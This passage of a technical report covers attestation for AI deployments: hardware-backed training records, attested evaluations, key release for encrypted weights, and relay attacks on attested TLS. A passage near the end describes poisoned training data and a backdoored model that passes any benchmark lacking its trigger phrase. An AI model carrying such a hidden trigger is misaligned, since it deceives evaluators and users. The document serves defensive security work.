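Chantasantitam and colleagues tested a prototype on Intel TDX with decision-tree models and small neural networks, using five datasets and two sizes of each model. The largest model took up 29 megabytes. The average time per request rose by 7 percent for the decision trees and 113 percent for the neural networks. In the worst case, requests took 3.73 times as long, although the largest absolute increase was under 2 milliseconds. Each monitored write took about half a microsecond, so models that did little calculation between writes slowed down the most.

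The researchers describe the total overhead as negligible, but their total includes about 2.5 seconds for starting and loading the VM. A server that stays on for weeks would go through startup once but incur the monitoring overhead on every request, so the per-request figures are more relevant to a service like the hospital's.

EVOLVE cannot yet protect a large language model. The prototype runs directly on the firmware without an operating system kernel, which NVIDIA's GPU drivers need, and the monitor cannot detect writes made by the GPU. The formal proofs cover only the monitor's functions that make security decisions.

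The published rules also protect the input, output and monitor, but do not list writes to the weights as violations. An attack that changed the chosen model's weights in memory might therefore leave all four flags at 1, unless another mechanism made those weights read-only.

### Reporting the model in an attestation token

A verifier also needs a standard way to receive information about a model. The IETF's Entity Attestation Token (EAT), published as RFC 9711 in April 2025, is a format for signed claims about a device or program, but it has no claims specific to AI. Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose some. Version 01 of their individual draft is dated 23 February 2026, with an expiry date of 27 August 2026. Its claims include:

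| Claim | Contents |
|---|---|
| ai-model-id | A name for the model |
| ai-model-hash | A hash of the weights and architecture as stored in a file |
| training-data-id | An identifier for the training dataset |
| input-policy-digest | A hash of the rules for what the model may receive |
| allowed-apis | The outside services that the agent may call |
| ai-sbom-ref | A reference to a list of the agent's software components |

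Tokens can contain other tokens. The outermost token might describe the hardware and contain a token for the confidential VM, which contains one for the agent, which contains one for each model. Different owners can sign different layers. In the draft's design, the launch digest covers the agent's code, and the agent's runtime checks each model provider's signature before loading the model. The main verifier can pass each layer to a specialist verifier that has the right keys, and must reject the whole token if any layer fails, unless its policy makes an exception.

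This would let a verifier record a separate authority for each layer, with the model owner's key beside the model hash. But the draft only recommends binding the claims to hardware where possible. Without that binding, the verifier has to trust that whoever signed the token reported the hash correctly. If an agent uses a proprietary model through a cloud service, the token may contain only the model's name, which the verifier has to match with a statement from the provider.

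The draft has no claim for a parent model, so a quantized model would look unrelated to the original. It also uses -44 to mean the hash function SHA-384, although the registry it cites assigns that number to SHA-512. Two programs could therefore check the same token differently.

A verifier can use a model hash only if it has the expected value to compare it with. Trzupek says standards groups need to define reference-value formats for weights and adapters, like those that exist for firmware. A CoRIM manifest can hold a digest of anything, but the model's publisher and the verifier must agree on which bytes to hash. OMS hashes the files in a folder, and Modelwrap hashes blocks of a disk image. Sharif hashes the weights in a fixed order or layer by layer, while Messous and colleagues hash the stored model file. The same weights can therefore have several different correct hashes, and the hospital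 needs the one its server reports.

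## What a chain back to the training pipeline requires

The hospital can use a matching hash of the weights to confirm that its server has loaded the model the developer published. The hash doesn't show what data the model was trained on, whether anyone changed the weights between training and publication, or which version produced the published test scores. To check these, the hospital needs a signed record of every step that produced the weights, and the records must link to one another.

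### The condition for an unbroken chain

Suppose a model goes through n steps. The record of step i contains four things:

record(i) = (inputs(i), code(i), environment(i), output(i))

The inputs are hashes of everything the step reads, such as a dataset or a set of starting weights. The code includes settings such as the learning rate. The environment is a measurement of the machine and software on which the code ran. The chain is unbroken if all of the following are true:

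1. For every step, a signer that the verifier accepts has signed the record.
2. For every step, the verifier accepts the code and the environment.
3. For every step except the last, output(i) is one of the inputs(i+1).
4. output(n) is the hash of the weights that the running server reports.

Here is a four-step example in which the developer never signed a record of the fine-tuning:

| Step | Inputs | Output | Signed record |
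|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Raw text R | Cleaned dataset D | Yes |
| Pretraining | D | Base model A | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | A and medical examples M | Tuned model B | No |
| Conversion | B | Served model C | Yes |

The hospital's server reports C, and the signed conversion record shows that C came from B, but without a signed fine-tuning record, nothing connects B to A. The developer may have fine-tuned A as it says, or it may have started from another base model, downloaded B from a stranger, or let an employee plant a backdoor. The signed records for data preparation and pretraining are still true, but they describe A, and the hospital has no evidence that the model it uses descends from A.

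In general, the proven history begins with the output of the last step that lacks an acceptable record. If only the record for data preparation had been missing, the hospital would have lost proof of just that step. A developer that cannot document everything at once should therefore start with the served model and work backward.

Real pipelines also branch. Fine-tuning uses the medical examples M as well as the base model, so M needs its own history. Evaluation runs a test on a model and outputs a score without changing the weights, so its record sits alongside the chain. That record applies only to the model whose hash it contains, so if the developer tests B but serves C, the score does not apply to C.

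The raw text R has no earlier record. Its hash identifies the text the developer used, but somebody still has to vouch for that text.

Who signs each record also matters. If an employee signs a record, the hospital has that person's word that the step happened as described. If the step ran in a TEE, the chip's signature can cover the record too, as it does in the Kettle build system.

### Recording each step in hardware

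*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) defines hardware-backed records for most of the steps in a language model's lifecycle. A confidential VM on Intel TDX runs each of these steps with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. The VM hashes the inputs and outputs and puts the hashes in its attestation report, along with the name of the operation and a challenge from the requester.

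| Operation | Hashed inputs | Hashed output |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Original dataset | Processed dataset |
| Training | Dataset, model architecture, settings, tokenizer | Trained model |
| Fine-tuning or quantization | Starting model, tokenizer, settings, type of change, and any dataset or adapter | Changed model |
| Evaluation | Model, tokenizer, test set | Score |

The VM's launch measurement identifies the code, and a separate GPU attestation covers the GPU's firmware and driver. Together they fill in the code and environment fields of the link condition.

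Large datasets cause a difficulty. They often stay on a disk that the host controls, and the training program reads records from it in random order. As with weights on a disk, hashing the whole file in advance is not safe, so PAL\*M hashes each record at the moment of reading. A normal running hash would depend on the order, so it uses a multiset hash, which turns each record d and its index into a large number and multiplies the numbers modulo a 2,048-bit prime:

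MSH = h(d₁ || 1) × h(d₂ || 2) × … × h(dₙ || n)

The product is the same in any order. The index stops the host from answering a request for record 7 with record 12, because the product would then contain h(d₁₂ || 7).

The same dataset now has two correct hashes, an ordinary one and a multiset one. If the preparation record contains the ordinary hash and the training record contains the multiset hash, the link between the records fails even though the data is identical. PAL\*M has an extra operation that reads the dataset and attests that both hashes came from it. A similar attestation could connect the hash of a developer's model files to the root hash that a server checks at startup.

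The researchers trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, on a large collection of novels. With the dataset in protected memory, the measurements added about three seconds to a run of nearly seven hours. With the dataset on disk, they lengthened the run from 401 to 425 minutes, or about 6 percent. Fine-tuning the larger Llama-3.1-8B took 262 minutes with the measurements and 258 without them.

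Data preparation slowed down more. Processing a hundredth of the novels took 379 seconds instead of 236, an increase of 60 percent, because hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds no matter how little else the program does with it. The researchers give 38 percent because they divide the added time by the longer total. The baseline in all of these comparisons is a machine already running in confidential mode, so they exclude the overhead of confidential mode itself.

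### Atlas

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, a framework from Intel Labs, add a public log and a way to join the records of different companies. A step in an Atlas pipeline works like this:

1. A client program beside the pipeline hashes every incoming file. A verification service checks the hashes against expected values in a transparency log.
2. The step runs in a TEE while the client records its settings and operations.
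3. The client hashes the output and signs a record of the step with a key generated in the TEE.
4. The signed record includes the hashes of the earlier records for every input that passed verification.
5. The record goes into the log, which is an extended version of Sigstore's Rekor.

Two conflicting records could name the same output file, so the link condition alone does not establish which record the pipeline relied on. Atlas establishes this by including the earlier records' hashes. A verifier can then follow the chain back as far as its policy requires.

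Atlas treats cloud companies, model-sharing sites and developers as possible attackers, but it trusts the service that runs the log. Spoczynski and colleagues expect the log to expose omissions. However, a log cannot contain a record that nobody submitted, so a verifier can detect a missing step only if its policy requires a record for it.

The two case studies were fine-tuning jobs. One used a version of BERT, an early language model, and the other used the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Spoczynski and colleagues report that training slowed by less than 8 percent in every test, and that most of the slowdown came from writing the records. Verification time rose in proportion to the model's size, and caching cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary, and they give the 8 percent limit for both jobs together, not a separate slowdown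 for each.

The Atlas prototype does not attest work done on a GPU, so most of the computation in training a modern language model would fall outside the protected area. Atlas is therefore more useful as a design for linking records than as evidence of how much overhead attestation adds to training.

### A gate that checks the records

Someone still has to turn away models that lack these records. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a "promotion gate" that examines each model, adapter, dataset or software package before it enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate does the following:

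- rejects file formats that can run code while a program loads them;
- verifies signatures and provenance statements, if there are any;
- scans packages and model files for malware;
- optionally takes in warnings from security tools, such as an unexpected network connection during a trial load.

The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the item and records the reason. For example, if a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code, the gate quarantines it and requests a safer format or a signature. If loading the model in a sandbox starts suspicious programs, the gate blocks the model.

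The training record that Tan and colleagues want comes close to meeting the link condition. It covers the dataset's version and hash, the training scripts, the software environment, the settings, the type of accelerator and the hash of the result. A Sigstore identity signs it as an in-toto statement, so the gate can verify who made the claims, but it has no hardware evidence that the training took place as described.

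The proposal is a four-page position paper from March 2026 and has no results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate against a counterfeit package like one that hit the PyTorch library, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score, so their planned count of false alarms on clean files matters just as much. They expect that scanning files will miss subtle backdoors.

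### Tying a test score to a model

A developer can publish a score for one model and serve another. It can also train on the test questions if it sees them in advance, while an auditor who wants to keep the questions secret may not get access to the weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, let the two sides meet inside a TEE:

1. The TEE starts from a public image and attests to a fresh public key.
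2. The developer sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends its encrypted test program and questions.
3. The TEE hashes all three and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can alter the hashes.
4. It publishes an attestation that links the three hashes to the score.
5. A server in another TEE later fetches that attestation and loads a model only if its hash matches. Each user can get an attestation linking the model, the score, the prompt and the answer.

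If the model is too big for the audit machine, a TEE can first quantize it, and the attestation from that step links the quantized model to the original.

The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues ran a quantized Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Machine | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
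|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| 8 cores, no enclave, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, unquantized model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave was only 10 percent slower than the same number of ordinary cores, but it cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's summary gives this ratio as 21.7, which is the cost ratio between an ordinary processor and a GPU.

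Most of that penalty disappears on a confidential GPU. PAL\*M ran MMLU on the unquantized Llama-3.1-8B with an H100, and attesting the evaluation lengthened it from 7.8 to 8.8 minutes at worst.

A harder problem is that the audited model may not be the served one. Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer serve the full model and use the quantized version's score as an approximation. In their tests, the two differed by more than seven points on MMLU, partly because the setups allowed different lengths of text. The attested conversion proves that one model came from the other, but not that they behave alike. The hospital should ask for a score whose record contains the hash of the model on its own server.

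### Proofs that do not depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that someone carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing anything about the secret inputs. A developer could use one to show that it trained a model on a particular dataset without disclosing the model or the dataset, and the hospital would not have to trust a chip maker. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof.

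*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) compares existing systems for proving training. One of them, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove a single training iteration of an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 iterations would take 102 days. *EVOLVE* (Chantasantitam et al.) cites an overhead of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use.

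Proofs of fine-tuning take less computation if the developer trains only a small adapter. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds of proving per step for a small adapter and 31 seconds for one with twice the rank. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would still take at least 47 hours. A laptop can then check the final proof in 181 milliseconds.

Liang and colleagues' system proves a model's test result, as Attestable Audits does, and does not involve the training run. The developer first commits to its weights, much as if it had published their hash. The auditor then chooses the test text, and the developer proves what score the committed weights get on it. The proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. These totals come from timing the main operations separately on artificial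 data. The last three letters of the system's name stand for "proof of training", but the proof does not show which data or code produced the weights.

| Method | What the evidence covers | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE (PAL\*M) | A whole training run | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 24 minutes on top of 401 |
| TEE (PAL\*M) | A whole fine-tuning run | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 4 minutes on top of 258 |
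| Zero-knowledge proof (Kaizen) | One training iteration | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter training | One fine-tuning step | Language model with an adapter | 17 to 31 seconds |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLMPoT) | One test, no training | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |

The rows use different hardware and models, so they are not directly comparable, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap. Of the two, only a TEE is practical today for training of any size. An auditor could also repeat the training and compare the result, as with a reproducible build. That requires the original data, arithmetic that gives identical results on both machines, and about as much computing power as the developer used.

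### Training on many accelerators

A TEE adds little overhead for a model that fits on one GPU, but developers pretrain large models on thousands of GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the overhead on one server with eight B200 GPUs by comparing its performance with confidential mode on and off. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field.

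| Model | Time per step, ordinary mode | Time per step, confidential mode | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The delay came from encrypting the data that the GPUs constantly exchange, while the calculations ran at full speed. Training therefore slows down more than answering prompts, for which Asad and Grunseid found an overhead of 1 to 3 percent on a well-configured system.

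Going beyond one server is harder. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this on the tested machines, so data has to travel through the processors at both ends. This encrypted path carried about 10 gigabytes per second in the tests, which did not measure training across several servers. A newer standard called TDISP would let the GPU and the network card join the protected area and exchange data directly, but the required hardware and drivers were not yet shipping for those machines in June 2026.

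Newer equipment protects a larger area. NVIDIA says confidential computing covers all of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. On 16 November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that these racks had reached up to twice the performance of the previous generation in the MLPerf training benchmark. MLPerf tests speed, not attestation, so the result doesn't show how much overhead a confidential training run would have. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* lists eleven cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

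Combining evidence from many machines is also unsolved. Multiset hashes help, because the hashes of a dataset's parts multiply to give the hash of the whole. But every machine would need its own attestation, and one corrupted machine could feed false updates into the shared model. *PAL\*M* and Spoczynski et al. both leave distributed training to future work. The production systems that *OTRO* (2026) mentions at Meta, Microsoft and Google are for inference.

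In late 2026, a developer could realistically offer the hospital attested fine-tuning, conversion and evaluation, each on a single server. The hospital would probably have to accept the developer's signature for the pretraining of a large base model, so the hardware-backed history would begin with the base model.

### A draft for the whole lifecycle

Companies would also need a common format for these records. Sharif's internet draft proposes one that covers the path from training data to individual answers. Version 00 was set to expire on 2 October 2026. The draft is intended for the standards track but, like the AMD and Intel profiles, has no backing from an IETF working group.

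The draft defines five signed records, for the training data, the weights, quantization, deployment and each answer. Each record after the first contains a hash of the previous one or refers to it by name. The training-data record puts the hashes of all the documents in a Merkle tree, so a developer can prove that one document was in the dataset without revealing the others. Proving that a document was absent is harder. A hospital that wanted to check that its patient records were not in the data would need to see the full list of hashes.

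The draft meets the link condition least well at the training step. The weights record contains the hash of the training-data record but has no field for the training code or environment. A developer could sign a clean dataset, train on a different one, and still produce a chain with valid signatures and hashes. The link between the data and the weights therefore rests on the signer's word, although Sharif describes the result as an "unbroken chain of cryptographic evidence". The draft also has no separate record for fine-tuning or evaluation.

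Hardware evidence appears only in the deployment record, which can hold an attestation report alongside the key that will sign the answers. The draft does not require the report to contain that key, so a dishonest host could attach a genuine report from a different machine.

A later version could fix these gaps by adding PAL\*M's fields to the training record and putting the hash of each record in an attestation report. The current draft is a reasonable outline of the records a buyer might ask for, but it is a poor basis for a product that has to work with other companies' verifiers.

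### Whether a complete chain makes a model trustworthy

If the developer overcomes these obstacles and gives the hospital an unbroken, hardware-backed chain from the raw text to the served model, there is a decent argument that the hospital should trust the model. Nobody could have swapped the weights between steps or skipped a safety fine-tuning that the developer advertised. Each step has a signer who is accountable for it. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find every model that depends on it.

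But all of that concerns the training process, not the content of the data. A training record would include the hash of a malicious document along with the rest, and the chain would still verify. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of any size. In the draft's example dataset of 15 million documents, that would be about one document in 60,000.

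Screening the training data and attesting the screening helps against known kinds of poisoning. However, researchers at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the wider problem of emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas, and notes that experimenters have caused it even with harmless or unrelated data. An auditor could read every document used to train the hospital's model, find nothing wrong, and still be mistaken about how the model will behave.

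Attested evaluations measure a model's behavior directly, which a record of its training inputs cannot do. However, they reveal only the behavior that the test triggers. A model with a backdoor triggered by one rare phrase will get an accurate, hardware-signed score on any benchmark that does not contain the phrase.

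## Releasing keys and accepting connections on the strength of the chain

Two programs act on the evidence described so far. The AI developer's key service decides whether to give the cloud company's machine the key to the encrypted weights, and the hospital's client software decides whether to send that machine patient records. Both have to make sure that what they send reaches only the machine described in the attestation report.

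### Releasing the key to the weights

The cloud company can store the encrypted weights without being able to use them. In a reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a machine gets the decryption key as follows:

1. The program in the TEE creates a fresh key pair and opens an encrypted connection to the key service.
2. It sends an attestation report that contains the new public key.
3. The key service verifies the report and compares it with a release policy.
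4. If the report passes, the service encrypts the weights' key to the new public key and sends back the result.
5. The program recovers the weights' key with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The cloud company's software forwards these messages, because in this design the TEE can communicate only through its host. The host can keep a copy of the reply, but only the program in the TEE has the private key that decrypts it. A host that replays an old report will get a reply encrypted to the old public key, and can't decrypt it unless the old private key has leaked.

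Developers commonly use two layers of keys. One key encrypts the model weights, and a second key, which never leaves the key service, encrypts the first. The machine sends the encrypted key with its attestation report, and the service decrypts the key and re-encrypts it for that machine.

The developer uses the release policy to set requirements for measurements and signers. For an AMD machine, the policy might require a genuine chip, a VM with debugging turned off, the digest of the developer's ID key, and a security version number of at least 5. It could also list exact launch digests, so that a stolen ID key would not be enough to get the weights.

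NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides responsibility for these decisions. The model provider writes the release policy. A key-release authority holds the reference values, enforces the policy and audits each release. By default, this authority does not administer the host or its VMs, so the machine's operators do not decide whether to trust it. The data owner decides who may use the model and how long to keep the outputs and logs.

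### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the key service:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service, in the developer's account | May already support attestation checks | A compromised cloud company or administrator account can get around the policy |
| A machine that belongs to the developer | The cloud account does not control the policy | The developer has to build a secure service, check attestation reports correctly and protect a connection over the internet |
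| The TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves protected memory | The developer still has to build the service, and some TEEs have nowhere to store a key permanently |

The cloud company's service is the most convenient, but a stolen password can defeat it. Suppose the developer keeps everything on AWS and an attacker takes over an administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and the key that protects them in Amazon's key service. The key's policy allows only an attested enclave to decrypt, so the attacker adds their own account to the policy, asks the service to decrypt, and downloads the weights. No enclave runs, so there is no attestation report to reject.

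Pattern Labs and Anthropic seem to overstate the benefit when they say that moving the service to the developer's own machine eliminates the risk of such an edit, because somebody administers that machine too. NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that confidential computing does not cover. A developer who stays with the cloud company's service could reduce the risk by denying everyday administrator accounts the right to edit the policy.

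The most dangerous models may need a key service that runs inside the TEE. The research organization RAND has defined five security levels for model weights, with the top two meant to withstand theft attempts by groups up to and including the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for these two levels as effectively ruling out every other option. If the TEE has no permanent storage, the service has to stay running and hold the key in encrypted memory, where a crash could destroy the only copy.

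None of these locations protects an unencrypted copy of the weights left over from training. The developer can destroy such copies after encrypting the model, or do the final training and the encryption inside a TEE.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline until a server needs to load the weights. A server that runs for weeks may need the key only once, so the service could be offline most of the time.

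### Encrypting to the right machine

The hospital has a similar problem with its patient records. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the service provider decrypts each prompt and forwards it to the TEE, so the provider can read it. The hospital needs end-to-end encryption, in which only the TEE can decrypt the prompt.

Most clients connect using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites. Normally, a certificate links the server's public key to a domain name. But the service provider usually controls the domain name, so it could get a valid certificate for a machine outside the TEE. The client must therefore also check that the attestation report contains the server's public key or a hash of it.

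The client compares the measurement in the attestation report with a signed one, and it can send a random number (a nonce) to rule out replayed reports. Unless the report is also tied to the public key used for the connection, a fresh report with the right measurement could still describe a different machine from the one the client is connected to.

### Tinfoil's client and router

Tinfoil's client software performs these checks before it sends a prompt:

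1. It gets the attestation report and follows the certificate chain to AMD's root certificate, which is built into the client.
2. It gets the signed measurements from Tinfoil's release workflow and checks the signature against Sigstore's root.
3. It compares the signed measurement with the one in the report.
4. It opens a TLS connection and checks that the server's public key is the one in the report.

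If the public keys differ, the client sends nothing. Tinfoil generates the TLS key pair inside the TEE and gives the software no way to export the private key.

By default, the JavaScript client saves time by getting the report, certificates and signed measurements together from a cache that Tinfoil runs. The cache cannot forge any of them because the client checks every signature. The report may be older than the connection, but the server still has to prove during the TLS handshake that it has the matching private key, so an old report is useful to an impostor only if that key has leaked.

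Web pages cannot inspect a connection's TLS key, so in browsers the client encrypts the body of each request with another public key from the attestation report. The headers stay readable. This encryption also lets the hospital put its own server in the middle to check who is using the model and add the account key, without that server seeing any prompts.

The client checks only Tinfoil's router, which then checks the model servers against the table of repositories in its measured code. Tinfoil's other systems can give the router the addresses of possible servers but cannot change the table. For each server, the router does the following:

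1. It verifies the attestation report against AMD's or Intel's certificates.
2. It finds the latest release in the model's repository and checks the release's signature and log entry.
3. It compares the measurement in the report with the one in the release.
4. It records the server's TLS key and requires that key for every request it forwards.

The router repeats the checks periodically and whenever a server's TLS key changes.

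Because the router accepts the latest release, anyone who can publish in a model's repository can change the code that reads the hospital's prompts. The router's measurement stays the same, so the hospital's client does not detect the change. Even if the hospital pins the router's exact hash, it has only signer pinning for the model server.

The hospital can find out which release it is using. The router publishes a list of the servers it has accepted, with each server's repository, release and expected measurement, and every response identifies the server that produced it. A client could compare the list with the releases an auditor has approved. But the router might accept a new release just after the client reads the list, and the client would then learn of the change only after sending its prompt. A router that enforced the hospital's own list of approved releases would be safer, but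 service could be interrupted whenever the hospital was slow to approve a new release.

The router also sends billing data out of the TEE. Tinfoil's list of this data includes the token count, the model, the time and the customer's account key, among other items, but no prompt or response text. A customer can confirm this by reading the published router code.

### Joining the GPU's evidence to the processor's

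Most of the computation happens on a GPU, which produces its own signed evidence. Intel (2026) calls GPU-only attestation incomplete because the GPU relies on a confidential VM to verify that it can be trusted and to manage the data it receives. The VM and the GPU exchange keys and encrypt the data passing between them.

Intel's Trust Authority service combines the two kinds of evidence into one result:

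1. Software on the machine collects an attestation report from the confidential VM and separate evidence from the GPU's driver.
2. Intel verifies the VM's report and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA.
3. NVIDIA compares the GPU's measurements with its reference values and returns a signed token.
4. Intel checks NVIDIA's token and places it inside its own, next to the claims about the VM.

One request can cover up to eight GPUs. The token gives an overall result and details for each GPU, such as whether debugging is off and which driver version is running. Since the overall result covers only the GPUs in the request, a policy should also check how many there are. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token. Intel can run the GPU check itself, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status.

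Valid evidence from a VM and a GPU does not prove that the two are connected. Suppose the cloud company runs a genuine confidential VM with an unprotected GPU, and has a protected GPU in another building. If nothing ties the evidence together, the company could submit the VM's report with the protected GPU's evidence. Intel would correctly approve the VM's report, NVIDIA would correctly approve the GPU's evidence, and the patient records would go to the unprotected GPU.

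Measured code inside the VM has to provide the link by checking the evidence of the GPU at the other end of its own encrypted channel and refusing to use any other GPU. Using the same nonce for both would not help, because the company could pass it to both machines.

Tinfoil runs this check at startup, when the VM tests each GPU with NVIDIA's verification tool and stops if one fails. The startup code is part of the VM's measurement, so a client that accepts the VM also relies on the GPU check. This is simpler for the client, but Intel's combined token gives customers a more direct way to reject a particular driver version.

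### When the report comes from another session

Attested TLS combines a TLS connection with an attestation report. In 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that several designs do not tie the report firmly enough to the connection.

One weakness is that a measurement identifies software, not a particular machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines designs in which the report replaces the server's usual certificate. In these designs, an attacker on the network could divert the hospital's connection to any server in the world that runs the same software in a TEE. An attacker who has broken into one such TEE can use it against every client that accepts that software.

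The other weakness is a relay attack. The simplest version works against a design that puts only a nonce in the report:

1. The hospital's client connects to the attacker's machine and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker sends the same nonce to a genuine confidential VM.
3. The VM returns a fresh, valid report containing the nonce.
4. The attacker passes the report to the client.
5. The client accepts it and encrypts the patient records with a session key that it shares with the attacker.

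Putting the server's public key in the report stops this version of the attack, because the attacker cannot complete the handshake without the private key. It does not stop an attacker who has obtained that key. A software bug could leak the key, or somebody could have created it outside the TEE and kept a copy. Poor random numbers could also make the key predictable.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the TLS session. Four used a single value: the random number in the client's first TLS message, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived from that first message, or the server's public key. The other three used combinations of these values. Using ProVerif, which searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, they found that none of the seven was secure.

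The researchers' condition for a secure design concerns a report *ev* that the client accepts in a session with secret *x*, and that the server issued in a session with secret *y*:

client accepts (ev, x) and server issues (ev, y) → x = y

In a relay attack, the client and the genuine server are in different sessions, so the secrets differ. The condition can hold at three levels, depending on which secret the report is tied to:

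| Level | Secret | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret from the key exchange | The two sides' key-exchange values |
| 2 | The client's handshake key | The shared secret and both sides' opening messages |
| 3 | The client's application key | The shared secret and all messages up to the end of the server's part of the handshake |

Level 3 matters most to the hospital because the application key encrypts the patient records. The tested designs send the report during the handshake, before the server has finished its part. The application key does not exist at that point, so the report cannot contain anything derived from it. Sardar and colleagues conclude that a report sent during the handshake can reach level 2 at most.

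#### How serious the flaw is

The researchers' list of affected products includes Contrast, Cocos AI (a confidential computing system for AI) and an AI service from Meta, which SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies as Private Processing for WhatsApp. Meta's original design used only the random number from the client's TLS message, so it was vulnerable to the simple relay attack. Contrast and Cocos AI combined a nonce with the server's public key.

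The official vulnerability entry for Cocos AI rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10. According to Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the vulnerability affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel machines, and an attacker needs the server's temporary TLS key to exploit it.

Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could get that key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes that the key can leak only through a physical attack on the machine. It therefore considers diversion a threat only if the connection reaches a machine where such an attack is feasible, and proposes checking which organization the machine belongs to. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) argues that these designs fail even without physical access. It cites a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors that could make them return values that were not random enough while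 reporting success. It does not claim that this flaw has exposed a TLS key in any attested TLS product.

A design that relies on a nonce alone is unsafe against anyone who can intercept the connection. One that includes the server's public key is much harder to attack, and a leaked private key would also defeat an ordinary TLS server. But customers use attestation partly because they do not trust the operator, who may be able to copy the key. Tinfoil's client, which is not on the researchers' list, is also secure only if the TLS key stays inside the TEE.

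Sardar and colleagues' draft counts 14 published vulnerability entries. That overstates the number of separate flaws, since seven of the entries concern software from one company, Privasys. Another, for Contrast, concerns policies that fail to detect some substituted container images, which is serious but not a problem with TLS.

One of the Cocos AI entries describes a simpler mistake. On AMD machines, the software could accept a report whose session data field was empty or missing. A verifier has to treat a missing value as a failure, just as it must with an ID_KEY_DIGEST of all zeros.

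Sources disagree on whether Contrast is still vulnerable. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), a vulnerability listing from 27 September, limits the problem to versions before 1.16.0. In their September draft, the researchers write that Contrast remains vulnerable.

### Attesting after the handshake

The proposed repair is to finish the TLS handshake first and attest afterward, when both sides have the application keys. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, describe how to do this in an internet draft. Version 03, dated 4 July 2026, uses a TLS function called an exporter, which lets both ends derive the same value from their session's secrets:

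exported value = TLS-Exporter("Attestation", request context, 32)

binding value = Hash(public key || exported value)

The request context comes from the client's request and can include a verifier's nonce. The exported value is 32 bytes long. The public key belongs to the certificate that the server uses to authenticate itself after the handshake.

If the hospital's client uses this method, the connection proceeds as follows:

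1. The client and server complete a normal handshake, in which the client checks the server's certificate.
2. The client requests attestation and sends the request context.
3. The machine calculates the binding value, puts it in an attestation report, and returns the report over the same connection.
4. The client calculates the binding value itself and compares the two. It also has the report verified.
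5. If everything matches, the client sends the patient records.

An attacker in the middle has one session with the client and another with the genuine machine. The two sessions give different exported values, so the binding value in the genuine machine's report does not match the one the client expects. This holds even if the attacker has stolen the server's private key. The certificate check also helps against diversion, because a server that only runs the same software should not have a certificate for the hospital's provider.

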